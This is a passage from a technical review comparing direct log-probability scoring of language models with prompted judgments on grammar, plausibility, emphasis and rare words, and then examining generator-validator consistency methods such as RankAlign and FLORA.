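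A higher score also does not show that a completion is the better answer. The most relevant evidence for two completions of one prompt is the comparison of 32 answers to the same question, where the more probable answers were on average no more likely to be correct, except on MATH500. The correlation was stronger across different questions, but that does not help in choosing between answers to the same one.

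The negative correlations on IFEval pose a particular problem for studies of base models. Suppose a prompt gives an AI character explicit rules of conduct, and the base model scores a completion that breaks them above one that follows them. The score could reflect a disposition to disobey, or it could reflect a general weakness at following written instructions, since base models also favored completions that broke harmless rules about the form of an answer. The researcher could check by replacing those rules with neutral ones, such as rules about the format of the reply, and seeing whether the model still favors the completion that breaks them.

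## Sentence probabilities compared with the model's own judgments of sentences

Grammar allows a cleaner test of readouts than exam questions do, because the sentences of a minimal pair differ in one feature, while two answers to an exam question differ in many ways. Linguists know which sentence in the pair is correct, so a researcher can count how often each readout picks it.

### Four tasks with three prompts each

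Hu and Levy ran this comparison on three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The four tasks move from plain word prediction toward questions about whole sentences.

| Task | Material | Direct scoring uses | The judgment prompt uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items | the probability of the real last word | the same word's probability after a question about what comes next |
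| Word comparison | 395 pairs | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | the same two words after a question that names both |
| Sentence judgment | 345 and 390 pairs from two syntax tests | the probabilities of the two sentences | "Yes" against "No" after a question about one sentence |
| Sentence comparison | the same pairs | the same probabilities | "1" against "2" after a question that shows both sentences |

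Each task had three judgment prompts: a short question directly before the text, an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question placed between the text and the model's answer.

Direct scoring was nearly always the most accurate method, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when given an instruction, and the longest question worked fairly well for the largest Flan-T5 on that task and for the two GPT-3.5 models on word comparison. Half of the direct scores for whole sentences were approximations, because Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. For these, Hu and Levy hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden words, which does not give the chain-rule probability of the sentence.

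Hu and Levy also measured agreement between the readouts. For each pair, they took the gap in log-probability between the right and wrong options under each readout, then correlated the gaps across items. Word prediction has no wrong option, so for that task they correlated the probabilities of the real last word. The correlation weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as the prompt moved further from the bare text. They ranked the tasks and prompts by intuition, so the result is only a broad trend.

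Direct scoring does better in the sentence-judgment task partly because of how that task counts a correct answer. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 when asked about "Every child has studied" and 0.6 when asked about "Every child have studied", with the rest on "No". It answers "Yes" both times and scores 50%, the same as guessing, even though "Yes" is more probable for the correct sentence. Direct scoring gets credit for that kind of difference. The sentence-comparison task removes this handicap by showing the model both sentences. Every model that did better than chance improved when it was shown both, but direct scoring was still usually more accurate.

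### Plausible and implausible events

The 395 word pairs come from an existing set of sentences about more and less typical events. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used the same set and added 391 items of two kinds. The implausible sentence is impossible in the easier kind, such as "The laptop bought the teacher," and only unlikely in the harder kind, such as "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy." Kauf and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT.

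Across all six models, direct scoring picked the plausible sentence in 93% to 97% of the easier items and 71% to 82% of the harder ones. People's average ratings favored the plausible sentence in 95% of the harder items. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every judgment prompt, and Mistral's accuracy depended on the prompt.

| Readout | Mistral base | Mistral instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
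| Direct scoring | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Choose sentence 1 or 2 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Yes or no, with a definition of "plausible" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Chance is 0.50 in every row except the last, where it is 0.25 because the model has to answer correctly for both sentences of a pair. A model that always answers "Yes" would score zero there, so the base model's score of 0.14 suggests that it often gave both sentences the same answer.

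Forced choice with the instruction-tuned Mistral is the only case in the table where a judgment prompt beat direct scoring, by 0.84 to 0.73. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with the same prompt, and so did Mistral when given a yes/no question with a careful definition. A researcher who tried only the forced choice on Mistral would conclude that asking works better. Kauf and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, so their result concerns the ordinary questions a researcher might try first.

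Instruction training usually left the accuracy of direct scoring unchanged or slightly lower. Mistral's accuracy fell the most, from 0.82 to 0.73. Across the models, much of the loss came from active-voice sentences.

Direct scoring also depends on which words the researcher counts. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues scored sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after a helpful context (the girl had dressed up as a canary) or an unhelpful one (Anna was a cute child). When they scored only the word "beak", its probability was higher after the helpful context in 90% to 99% of the items, depending on the model. When they scored the whole sentence, the share fell to 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, the model's predictions adjust to a story about a girl with a beak, and in some cases the rest of the sentence is more probable after the unhelpful context.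 Scoring a whole completion could hide a preference in the same way if the completion begins with an unexpected act and then describes its ordinary consequences.

### Task demands

Besides knowing grammar, a model answering a judgment prompt has to interpret the question, apply it to the quoted sentence and reply in the requested form. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name.

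If task demands explain the gap between the two measures, the gap should be widest for the least capable models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested this on 13 base models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the word-prediction task, models predicted the last word of a short passage. The grammar task used 650 pairs from BLiMP, the set of English minimal pairs, and a smaller set of pairs from another study.

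The grammar gap was measured in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time under direct scoring and 60% of the time under a judgment prompt has log odds of 2.20 and 0.41, a gap of 1.79. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is a larger change than a rise from 50% to 55%.

Direct scoring generally did better, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The statistical evidence was strong for word prediction (p = 0.005), but the grammar result was barely significant (p = 0.046). On grammar, the gap did not shrink for the Pythia and OLMo families because their judgments stayed close to chance at every size tested.

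Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. Its direct scores for the last word rose quickly and leveled off, while its answers to the question about the next word kept improving for longer. A judgment prompt may therefore miss an ability that direct scoring can already detect in a base model that is small or early in training.

"Task demands" is an informal idea. Hu and Frank treated a readout as less demanding when it resembled the model's training task or limited the possible answers, which comes close to assuming that direct scoring is the purer measure. Their results still support their account, because that assumption doesn't imply their prediction that the gap shrinks as models get larger. However, they used only one judgment prompt for each task, and a different prompt could have changed the size of the gap.

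### The exchange in PNAS

The outcome of a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) depended on the method used to test the models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. They reported accuracy near chance in some tasks, unstable answers and a bias toward "yes". They took these results as a sign that the models' knowledge of language has characteristics that human performance lacks.

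Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalyzed the same material. They wrote a partner for each sentence, differing only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities of the two. By this measure, accuracy was at or near 100% for every construction except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("The rat the cat chased escaped"). People did no better than chance on those sentences either, at 47.1%. The more improbable a sentence was compared with its partner, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two OpenAI models, davinci2 and davinci3.

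Dentella and colleagues had let the models reply freely and coded the replies as right or wrong, while the human participants pressed one of two keys. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the instructions that the human participants had received, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. The two older models, davinci2 and davinci3, still performed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the original labels more often than people did.

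Some of those labels were doubtful. Dentella and colleagues marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. They gave the same label to sentences that use "themselves" for one person, which many speakers consider correct. A readout that matches the labels perfectly would therefore differ from the judgments of a large share of speakers on these sentences.

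Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the reanalysis had replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs, and had added new sentences. This is a fair objection to comparing the models' accuracy on pairs with people's accuracy on single sentences, because choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one on its own, but it does not undermine the finding that the models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), an outside review, also concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification, because the same sentences in minimal pairs gave nearly perfect scores on most constructions.

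In this exchange, changing the readout raised the older models' accuracy from near chance to near perfect on nearly the same material. Rewording the judgment prompt was enough to get good answers from GPT-4 about single sentences. Judgment prompts can therefore work, but a bad result can come from the wording, the model's size or its training, not only from a lack of grammatical knowledge.

Yes/no questions still shift the answers of newer models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing a neutral choice between A and B with an equivalent yes/no question in English raised the number of responses on one side by 31% to 203% across five models, including GPT-4o. The rate of yes or no answers is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how often a model accepts something.

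### Whether judgments report the model's own probabilities

If a model's judgments of sentences drew on the same information as its probabilities, prompting it for judgments would be a noisy way to measure those probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used eight judgment prompts on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The test set had 1,048 pairs of sentences, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from examples in a linguistics journal.

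Both readouts give a number for each pair. Under direct scoring, it is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For prompts that show both sentences, the number comes from the model's preference between the answers "1" and "2", averaged over the two orders in which the sentences can appear:

ΔMeta = ½ × [ preference for sentence 1 when it comes first + preference for sentence 1 when it comes second ]

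Here "preference" means the log-probability of the answer that picks sentence 1 minus the log-probability of the other answer. The average cancels any bias toward one position.

If a model could introspect, meaning that it had special access to its own probabilities, its judgments should predict its own scores better than they predict another model's. But similar models behave alike, so a model's judgments will also predict a similar model's scores fairly well. Song and colleagues therefore correlated the judgments of every model A with the scores of every model B, and tested whether the correlation was higher when A and B were the same model, after allowing for how similar the two were. The best comparison came from versions of one model that had the same design but started training from different random numbers. If, for example, a model's judgments correlate at 0.20 with both its own scores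 and those of another version, the judgments contain information about grammar that the two versions share, and nothing specific to that model.

A model's judgments predicted the scores of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But after accounting for similarity, models predicted their own scores slightly worse than expected, so there was no same-model effect. Song and colleagues repeated the test on word prediction, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and again found no effect.

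The overall correlation between judgments and scores never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A correlation this weak would make a small same-model effect hard to detect. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might show one. They restricted the grammar analysis to the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model gets right can't reveal introspection.

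Both readouts were accurate, but the link between them was weak. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two readouts are each right on 90% of the pairs but make unrelated mistakes, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the pairs, and their kappa is zero. A kappa of 0.25 therefore means that the readouts tended to fail on different pairs, so one can't substitute for the other on a particular pair.

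Song and colleagues also found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate under direct scoring, while larger models were more accurate when asked for a judgment. This goes further than Hu and Frank's result, in which the gap shrank but did not reverse.

### Emphasis and unusual notation

Pasternak found a larger reversal by testing whether models understand emphasis. "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" means that she did nothing else yesterday, while "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" means that she swam on no other day. Both sentences are grammatical, so only the context determines which is right. The test has 282 pairs of six kinds, including answers to questions ("Who did Phil give a book to?" calls for emphasis on the recipient) and corrections ("Sarah didn't buy the GREEN shirt"). Pasternak wrote each pair in eight notations: capital letters, underlining, and two forms each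 of boldface, italics and generic emphasis. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters, on all 2,256 resulting pairs.

Direct scoring did better than chance for every model, and better than both kinds of judgment prompt for the smaller ones. Forced choice improved with model size and beat direct scoring by a wide margin in the larger versions of Google's Gemma 4. The largest Gemma 4 scored 95.3% and 91.7% with the two forced-choice prompts, the best results of any model and method. A Qwen3.5 model came next with 91.3%, also under forced choice. Yes/no questions about one sentence at a time usually did worse than forced choice, especially in larger models.

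Pasternak removed the context from every pair as a control. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, so some of the emphasized words were easier to guess than others. But the context accounted for most of their success.

The proposed explanation for why forced choice did better is that the models seldom add emphasis unless asked, and the contexts contained none. This could mislead direct scoring. Suppose, for example, that the context makes emphasis on "swam" three times as fitting as emphasis on "yesterday", but the model's formatting habits make a bold tag five times as likely before the last word as before a verb. The sentence that emphasizes "yesterday" is then more probable by five to three, even though the model correctly reflects which emphasis fits the context. Forced choice avoids this problem because the emphasis is already in the prompt and the model only has to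 produce "A" or "B". The prompt also shows both sentences, which makes the difference between them plain.

To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the familiar notations with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday", which models are even less likely to write unprompted. If unfamiliar notation hurts direct scoring more than forced choice, the lead of forced choice should grow. The accuracy of direct scoring did fall further than that of forced choice in nearly every model, and the number of model-prompt pairs in which forced choice significantly beat direct scoring rose from five to twelve. Direct scoring still did better than chance for every model, so the models had learned something about emphasis that is not tied to boldface or capitals.

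The experiment supports the claim that forced choice works better with odd notation. It doesn't show which of the two proposed reasons explains this, since a forced choice both puts the emphasis in the prompt and shows the sentences side by side. The yes/no question only puts the emphasis in the prompt, and it did badly. This suggests that the side-by-side comparison matters more, although Pasternak notes that a better-worded question might have helped.

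### Rare words

Rare words also make sentences unlikely, but they had a different effect. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 kinds of BLiMP pair with common, rare and very rare words, making 1,000 pairs for each kind at each level. A typical common word appears about ten times per million words, and a typical very rare word appears less than once per ten million. They tested seven base models and three instruction-tuned versions.

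As the words became rarer, the base models' log-probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, which is about a thirteenfold drop in probability if the logarithms are natural. The accuracy of direct scoring fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. A rare noun or adjective usually appears in both sentences of a pair, so its effect on their probabilities mostly cancels, as the account of messages and errors predicts.

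Accuracy fell more when the test depended on what a particular verb allows. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" takes no object. On one set of such passive sentences, accuracy fell by about 14 points under direct scoring and 15 under a yes/no question. On another set, which tested verbs that can drop their object, it fell by 1.6 points under direct scoring and 14.4 under the yes/no question. Direct scoring started lower, however, at 66.6% compared with 87.0% for the yes/no question.

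Some of these declines reflect poor test sentences. Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs. On the kinds of pair where models got worse, the speakers were right in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of pairs on which they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and with the rarest words this was most often because they didn't know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers supported, the models' decline under the yes/no question shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

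### Which readout is more accurate

White and Arase's averages over the three levels of rarity give the most direct comparison of base and instruction-tuned models. White and Arase counted a yes/no answer as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one, which avoids the threshold that lowered models' scores in Hu and Levy's sentence-judgment task.

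| Model | Direct scoring | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 85.1% |
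| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 87.2% |

Five of the seven base models, including two with only 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, did better when asked to judge the sentences than under direct scoring. Song and colleagues, however, found direct scoring more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters. The test sentences may explain the conflict. People rated the naturalness of the original BLiMP sentences at about 4 out of 5, but rated even the new sentences with common words at only 2 to 3. Awkward sentences may reduce accuracy more under direct scoring than when models are asked, as random symbols did in Pasternak's experiment. The two studies also used different prompts and rules for counting an answer as correct. The base version of Mistral 7B did better under direct scoring both here and in the plausibility tests of Kauf and colleagues.

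Direct scoring also improved when White and Arase put a sentence before each test sentence stating that the next one is grammatically acceptable. The base models' average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.7%. Researchers can use this method to focus a base model's scoring on grammar without requiring the model to answer a question.

Direct scoring can become unreliable after instruction training. In Gemma 4 31B, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 58.9%, while accuracy on the yes/no question improved. White and Arase write that instruction training consistently lowered the accuracy of direct scoring, but their figures show a small rise for Llama. They suggest that the probability of a bare sentence in such a model may reflect its habits in dialogue more than grammar. This could also explain Gemma 4's large gap in Pasternak's experiment, because that model's sentence probabilities were poor even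 on ordinary grammar. Pasternak tested no base models. Running the same emphasis pairs on the base version of Gemma 4 would show whether post-training caused the gap.

Comparing sentence probabilities directly works better for small base models, models partway through training, and pairs in which anything unusual appears in both sentences. Asking the model to choose between the two sentences, with the options shown in both orders, is often more accurate for large models and instruction-tuned ones, particularly if the sentences differ in some unusual feature whose effect on probability doesn't cancel. A yes/no question about a single sentence is the least reliable method, and comparing the probability of "Yes" across two sentences is safer than counting which ones get a "yes".

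When two texts express different dispositions, such as agreeing and refusing, the effects of their wording on probability don't cancel. That weakens the case for scoring the texts directly, but it doesn't make a judgment prompt reliable in a small base model. Researchers can first test the prompt on the same model, in the same format, using pairs with known answers. If the model can't pick "Every child has studied" over "Every child have studied" in that format, its answers about the AI in the story mean little.

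## Answers a model generates but then rejects

The grammar tests used sentences written by researchers, but a judgment prompt can also ask a model whether its own answer is right. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15 and then responded "False" to the claim that 7+8=15. The model acts as a generator when it produces the answer and as a validator when it judges it. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which the two agree.

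### Why a simple check is too weak

The simplest test is to ask a model a question, ask it whether its answer is correct, and count how often it approves. A model that approves everything gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues prevent this with two kinds of randomization.

In the version that randomizes correctness, a coin flip decides whether the prompt asks the generator for a correct or an incorrect answer. The validator then judges whether the answer is correct, without access to the request. The pair counts as consistent if the validator accepts an answer that was requested to be correct or rejects one that was requested to be incorrect. A model that always approves scores 50%, because half of the requests were for incorrect answers.

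In the other version, the validator is given two texts in random order, labeled A and B, and has to pick one. If the request was to make a sentence funnier, the texts are the original sentence and the generator's rewrite, and the model is consistent if the validator picks the rewrite. A model that always answers "A" scores 50%.

A low score under either version can come from a weak generator as well as from a weak validator. Suppose a model solves a kind of puzzle 40% of the time, can always produce a wrong solution on request, and never misjudges a solution. If half the requests are for right solutions and half for wrong ones, it is consistent on 40% of the first kind and all of the second, so its score is 70%. In every inconsistent case, the validator correctly rejects the answer. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong, if it makes the same mistakes as generator and validator.

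### Results from 2023

Li and colleagues tested four models on six tasks. The table omits OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which averaged 77.0%. Alpaca-30B is a larger version of the instruction-trained Alpaca. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Task | What the generator has to do | Randomized | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | add or subtract numbers of up to five digits | correctness | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
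| Plan arithmetic | change one number in 4×19 + 3×11 to reach a target | correctness | 66.0% | 62.0% | 50.2% |
| Harmful questions | reply harmlessly, or harmfully, to a harmful question | correctness | – | – | 51.6% |
| Prompt prioritization | stay true to a persona when the task conflicts with its views | order | 79.6% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| Trivia questions | give one correct and one misleading answer | order | 89.6% | 95.3% | 79.9% |
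| Style transfer | rewrite a text to be, say, more humorous | order | 92.6% | 94.3% | 74.6% |
| Average | | | 79.1% | 75.8% | 59.9% |

The OpenAI models have no score on harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to every question. GPT-4's average is lower than GPT-3.5's only because of the prompt prioritization task. Without it, GPT-4 would average 81.8% and GPT-3.5 79.0%. Alpaca scored close to chance on four of its six tasks. Li and colleagues ran the tests in June 2023, so the scores are a historical baseline and don't describe current models.

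Alpaca was also trained to be more consistent, without labeled data, through a method called consistency fine-tuning. The model generates answers and judges them. The method discards every pair in which the answer and the judgment disagree, then trains the model to make the remaining responses more probable. The improved model produces new pairs for the next round.

Average consistency rose to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three, which probably explains why the paper gives Alpaca's new score as 93% in one place and 94% in another. The starting score is 59.9% in the comparison with the OpenAI models but 65.1% in the training experiment, where Alpaca reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training therefore accounts for about 29 points of the gain, and the change in prompting for about 5.

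Filtering was essential, since training on all the pairs left consistency at 63.4%. The gains also carried over to trivia questions from a collection not used in training, where consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1%.

Greater consistency usually came with better answers, but not always. The generator's average score across the six tasks rose from 63.9% to 77.5% after two rounds, then fell to 73.9% after the third, although consistency was still rising. In the third round, the generator's accuracy on plan arithmetic dropped from 62.5% to 47.5%, although consistency was 97% at the end of the round. This may be because the validator had to judge only whether the equation was true, while the generator also had to change exactly one number. The validator could therefore accept a wrong answer that changed two numbers.

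### Comparing scores for every candidate

The 2023 test covers only answers that the model wrote, which tend to be ones it gives a high probability. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, argue that the two roles should agree on all candidate answers, because people also use models to judge text from other sources. Their test gives each candidate two scores:

validator score = log [ P(yes) / P(no) ]

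generator score = log [ P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) ]

The validator score comes from a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The generator score uses the probability of the answer's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". The correlation between the two scores measures consistency.

The yes/no answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, conflicted with its continuation probabilities in both directions. It answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but it gave "mammal" such a low probability as a continuation that the pair ranked only 554th among the test items. For olives, "fruit" was the most probable continuation, yet the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

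An overall correlation can be high because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues also computed it among the correct answers alone. For Gemma-2-2B, this correlation was moderate on categories such as poodle and mammal, and close to zero on predicting the last word of a passage.

Their training method, RankAlign, takes pairs of items for which the generator clearly scores one answer above the other, and trains the validator to reproduce that order. It minimizes:

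loss = −log σ( log P(yes | item the generator ranks higher) − log P(yes | item the generator ranks lower) )

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the validator's two probabilities are equal, approaches zero when the validator strongly agrees with the generator's order, and grows when the validator reverses that order.

| Task for Gemma-2-2B | Correlation among correct answers, before | After | Generator accuracy, before | After |
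|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.55 | 0.88 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Synonyms in context | 0.33 | 0.68 | 77.7% | 51.1% |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.57 | 88.6% | 44.5% |

Generator accuracy here counts an answer as accepted if it is among the model's 100 most probable tokens. Rodriguez and colleagues report an average gain in correlation of 0.318 and only mild losses in accuracy. The losses were mild for the categories, but on trivia questions the generator lost half its accuracy, and the share of correct answers that the validator accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8%, even though the two agreed more. The Llama models they tested lost little generator accuracy on the trivia and last-word tasks.

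The gains sometimes transferred to other tasks. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on synonyms by 0.134, but training it on trivia questions lowered its correlation on categories by 0.203. Training the generator to follow the validator's order worked less well. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the generator's probabilities are more reliable because answering a prompt is close to what a base model learns to do, while judging answers depends more on later training.

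The poodle example also shows a weakness in the measure. People who complete "A poodle is a kind of" mostly write "dog", so a model can give "mammal" a low probability even if it rates the statement that poodles are mammals as certainly true. The generator score depends on how common an answer is as well as whether it is correct, and correct answers compete with each other for probability, as different wordings do in surface form competition. Even a perfectly consistent model would therefore not reach a perfect correlation.

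### What a consistent agent would do

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, work out what relation should hold instead. They start from an idealized agent that is unsure which answers to a question are right. Its beliefs take the form of a probability distribution over answer keys, where a key v marks every possible answer as right or wrong. For a given answer y, these beliefs determine three probabilities:

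- P_V(y) is the probability that the agent says y is right. It equals the total probability of the keys that mark y right.
- P_G(y) is the probability that it says y when a prompt requests a correct answer. The agent draws a key and picks one of the answers marked right. Its habits π(y | v) determine which one, and they may strongly favor common answers.
- P_G′(y) is the probability that it says y when a prompt requests an incorrect answer. The agent draws a key and picks one of the answers marked wrong, following habits π′(y | v).

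The agent gives y as a correct answer only under keys that mark y right. The chance of this is therefore the chance that it holds y to be right, multiplied by its average chance of picking y when it does:

P_G(y) = P_V(y) × average of π(y | v) over keys that mark y right

By the same reasoning, for a request for an incorrect answer:

P_G′(y) = (1 − P_V(y)) × average of π′(y | v) over keys that mark y wrong

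Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the theorem:

P_V(y) / (1 − P_V(y)) = [ P_G(y) / P_G′(y) ] × r(y)

The left side is the validator's odds that y is right, and r(y) is the average of π′ over the keys that mark y wrong, divided by the average of π over the keys that mark y right. The proof requires P_V(y) to lie strictly between 0 and 1, since otherwise there would be no keys to average over in one of the two groups.

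Suppose the question asks for a noble gas and r = 1. The agent says "helium" with probability 0.4 when asked for a correct answer and 0.04 when asked for an incorrect one. For "oganesson", a very rare element, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001. Each answer is 10 times as likely when the agent is asked for a correct answer, so the validator should accept either one with probability 10/11, or about 91%, even though the generator writes "helium" 400 times as often.

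When r = 1, the agent is as likely to give an answer it thinks is right when it wants a right one as it is to give that answer when it thinks it is wrong and wants a wrong one. For example, if the agent is 91% sure that helium qualifies, it says "helium" 44% of the time in the first case (0.4 ÷ 0.91) and 44% of the time in the second (0.04 ÷ 0.09). How readily the agent produces the answer therefore cancels out.

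In general, r need not be close to 1. For example, an agent with no idea of someone's birthday names any particular date with probability 1/365, whether it is asked for the right date or a wrong one. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, but the odds that the date is right are 1 to 364, so r is 1/364. This does little harm to a ranking, because r is the same for every date and shifts all the log scores equally.

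The correction fails when r differs between answers to the same question. Suppose two answers both have validator odds of 10, but one is a popular decoy that the agent is three times as ready to offer when asked for a wrong answer. That answer has r = 3, so its ratio is 3.3 instead of 10. Rodriguez and colleagues leave r out of their score because they assume an answer's frequency affects both kinds of request alike. They acknowledge they cannot estimate r even for simple examples.

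### The gap after correcting for frequency

Without r, the theorem suggests a frequency-corrected generator score:

corrected score = log P(answer | request for a correct answer) − log P(answer | request for an incorrect answer)

A model has no actual distribution over answer keys, and its response when asked for a wrong answer may be a poor substitute for the agent's. Post-training seldom covers such requests, and small models or base models may handle them badly. An alternative that takes less compute is to subtract the answer's log-probability with no question before it from its log-probability given the question. This is close to the mutual-information correction for multiple-choice answers, which puts a short neutral phrase before the answer instead.

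Rodriguez and colleagues tested both corrections on prepared sets of right and wrong answers to three kinds of task: following instructions (IFEval), writing Python functions (HumanEval) and naming members of a category. Each percentage in the table is the probability that a right answer outscores a wrong one to the same prompt; random scoring would give 50%. The second number in each cell is the score's correlation with the validator's log-odds.

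| Generator score | IFEval, Gemma 2 9B | HumanEval, Gemma 4 31B | Categories, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | 57.5%, 0.163 | 65.7%, 0.341 | 66.9%, 0.315 |
| Minus log-probability with no question | 81.0%, 0.440 | 72.9%, 0.224 | 77.7%, 0.500 |
| Minus log-probability on a request for a wrong answer | 64.5%, 0.253 | 71.1%, 0.385 | 81.2%, 0.480 |

Part of the apparent gap between generator and validator therefore came from frequency. The paper reports that both corrections improved both measures on every task, but its figures show one exception on HumanEval, where subtracting the log-probability with no question lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224.

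One IFEval prompt asks for a sentence about uncomfortable boots to be turned into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Short, generic emails with too few placeholders got high raw scores, and the correlation between raw and validator scores was −0.24. Subtracting each email's log-probability without the prompt from its raw score raised the correlation to 0.64, with no change to the model.

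The training method, FLORA, builds the correction into a ranking loss. When the validator rates one of two answers to the same prompt clearly higher, FLORA trains the generator to give that answer the higher corrected score. This is the opposite direction from RankAlign, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which the validator was stronger than the generator. FLORA also trains both roles on labeled examples, and it drops any pair in which the validator's order would lower the score of a correct answer or raise that of an incorrect one.

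The next table gives the correlation before and after training. Each FLORA figure is the better of two versions, one for each correction.

| Model and task | Untrained | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.409 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, HumanEval | 0.304 | 0.695 | 0.685 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, IFEval | 0.215 | 0.328 | 0.447 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, categories | 0.429 | 0.704 | 0.694 |
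| Gemma 2 9B, IFEval | 0.355 | 0.299 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 2 9B, categories | 0.480 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

Generator and validator scores in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 were only weakly to moderately correlated before training, even after correction. These correlations cannot be used to measure progress since 2023, because the 2023 figures are percentages of agreement on generated answers, not correlations over prepared ones. Both models are open and of moderate size, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

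FLORA also made the generator better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 4 on HumanEval, the chance that a right solution outscored a wrong one rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, but only to 87.9% when the correction was left out of training. The validator's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 88.3%. For Qwen 3.5 on HumanEval, however, ordinary training on the labeled examples did better than FLORA, reaching 94.1% against 88.9% for the better FLORA version. IFEval had only 20 test prompts, so small differences there mean little.

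Rodriguez and colleagues showed that FLORA improves how a model scores prepared answers, many of which the model would rarely produce. They did not show that it improves the answers the model writes under greedy decoding. A model can rank the prepared answers correctly and still write the same wrong answer as before.

### Correct answers that never appear

A model can also score an answer as correct but almost never write it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this for factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, under a given scoring method, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. A share of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

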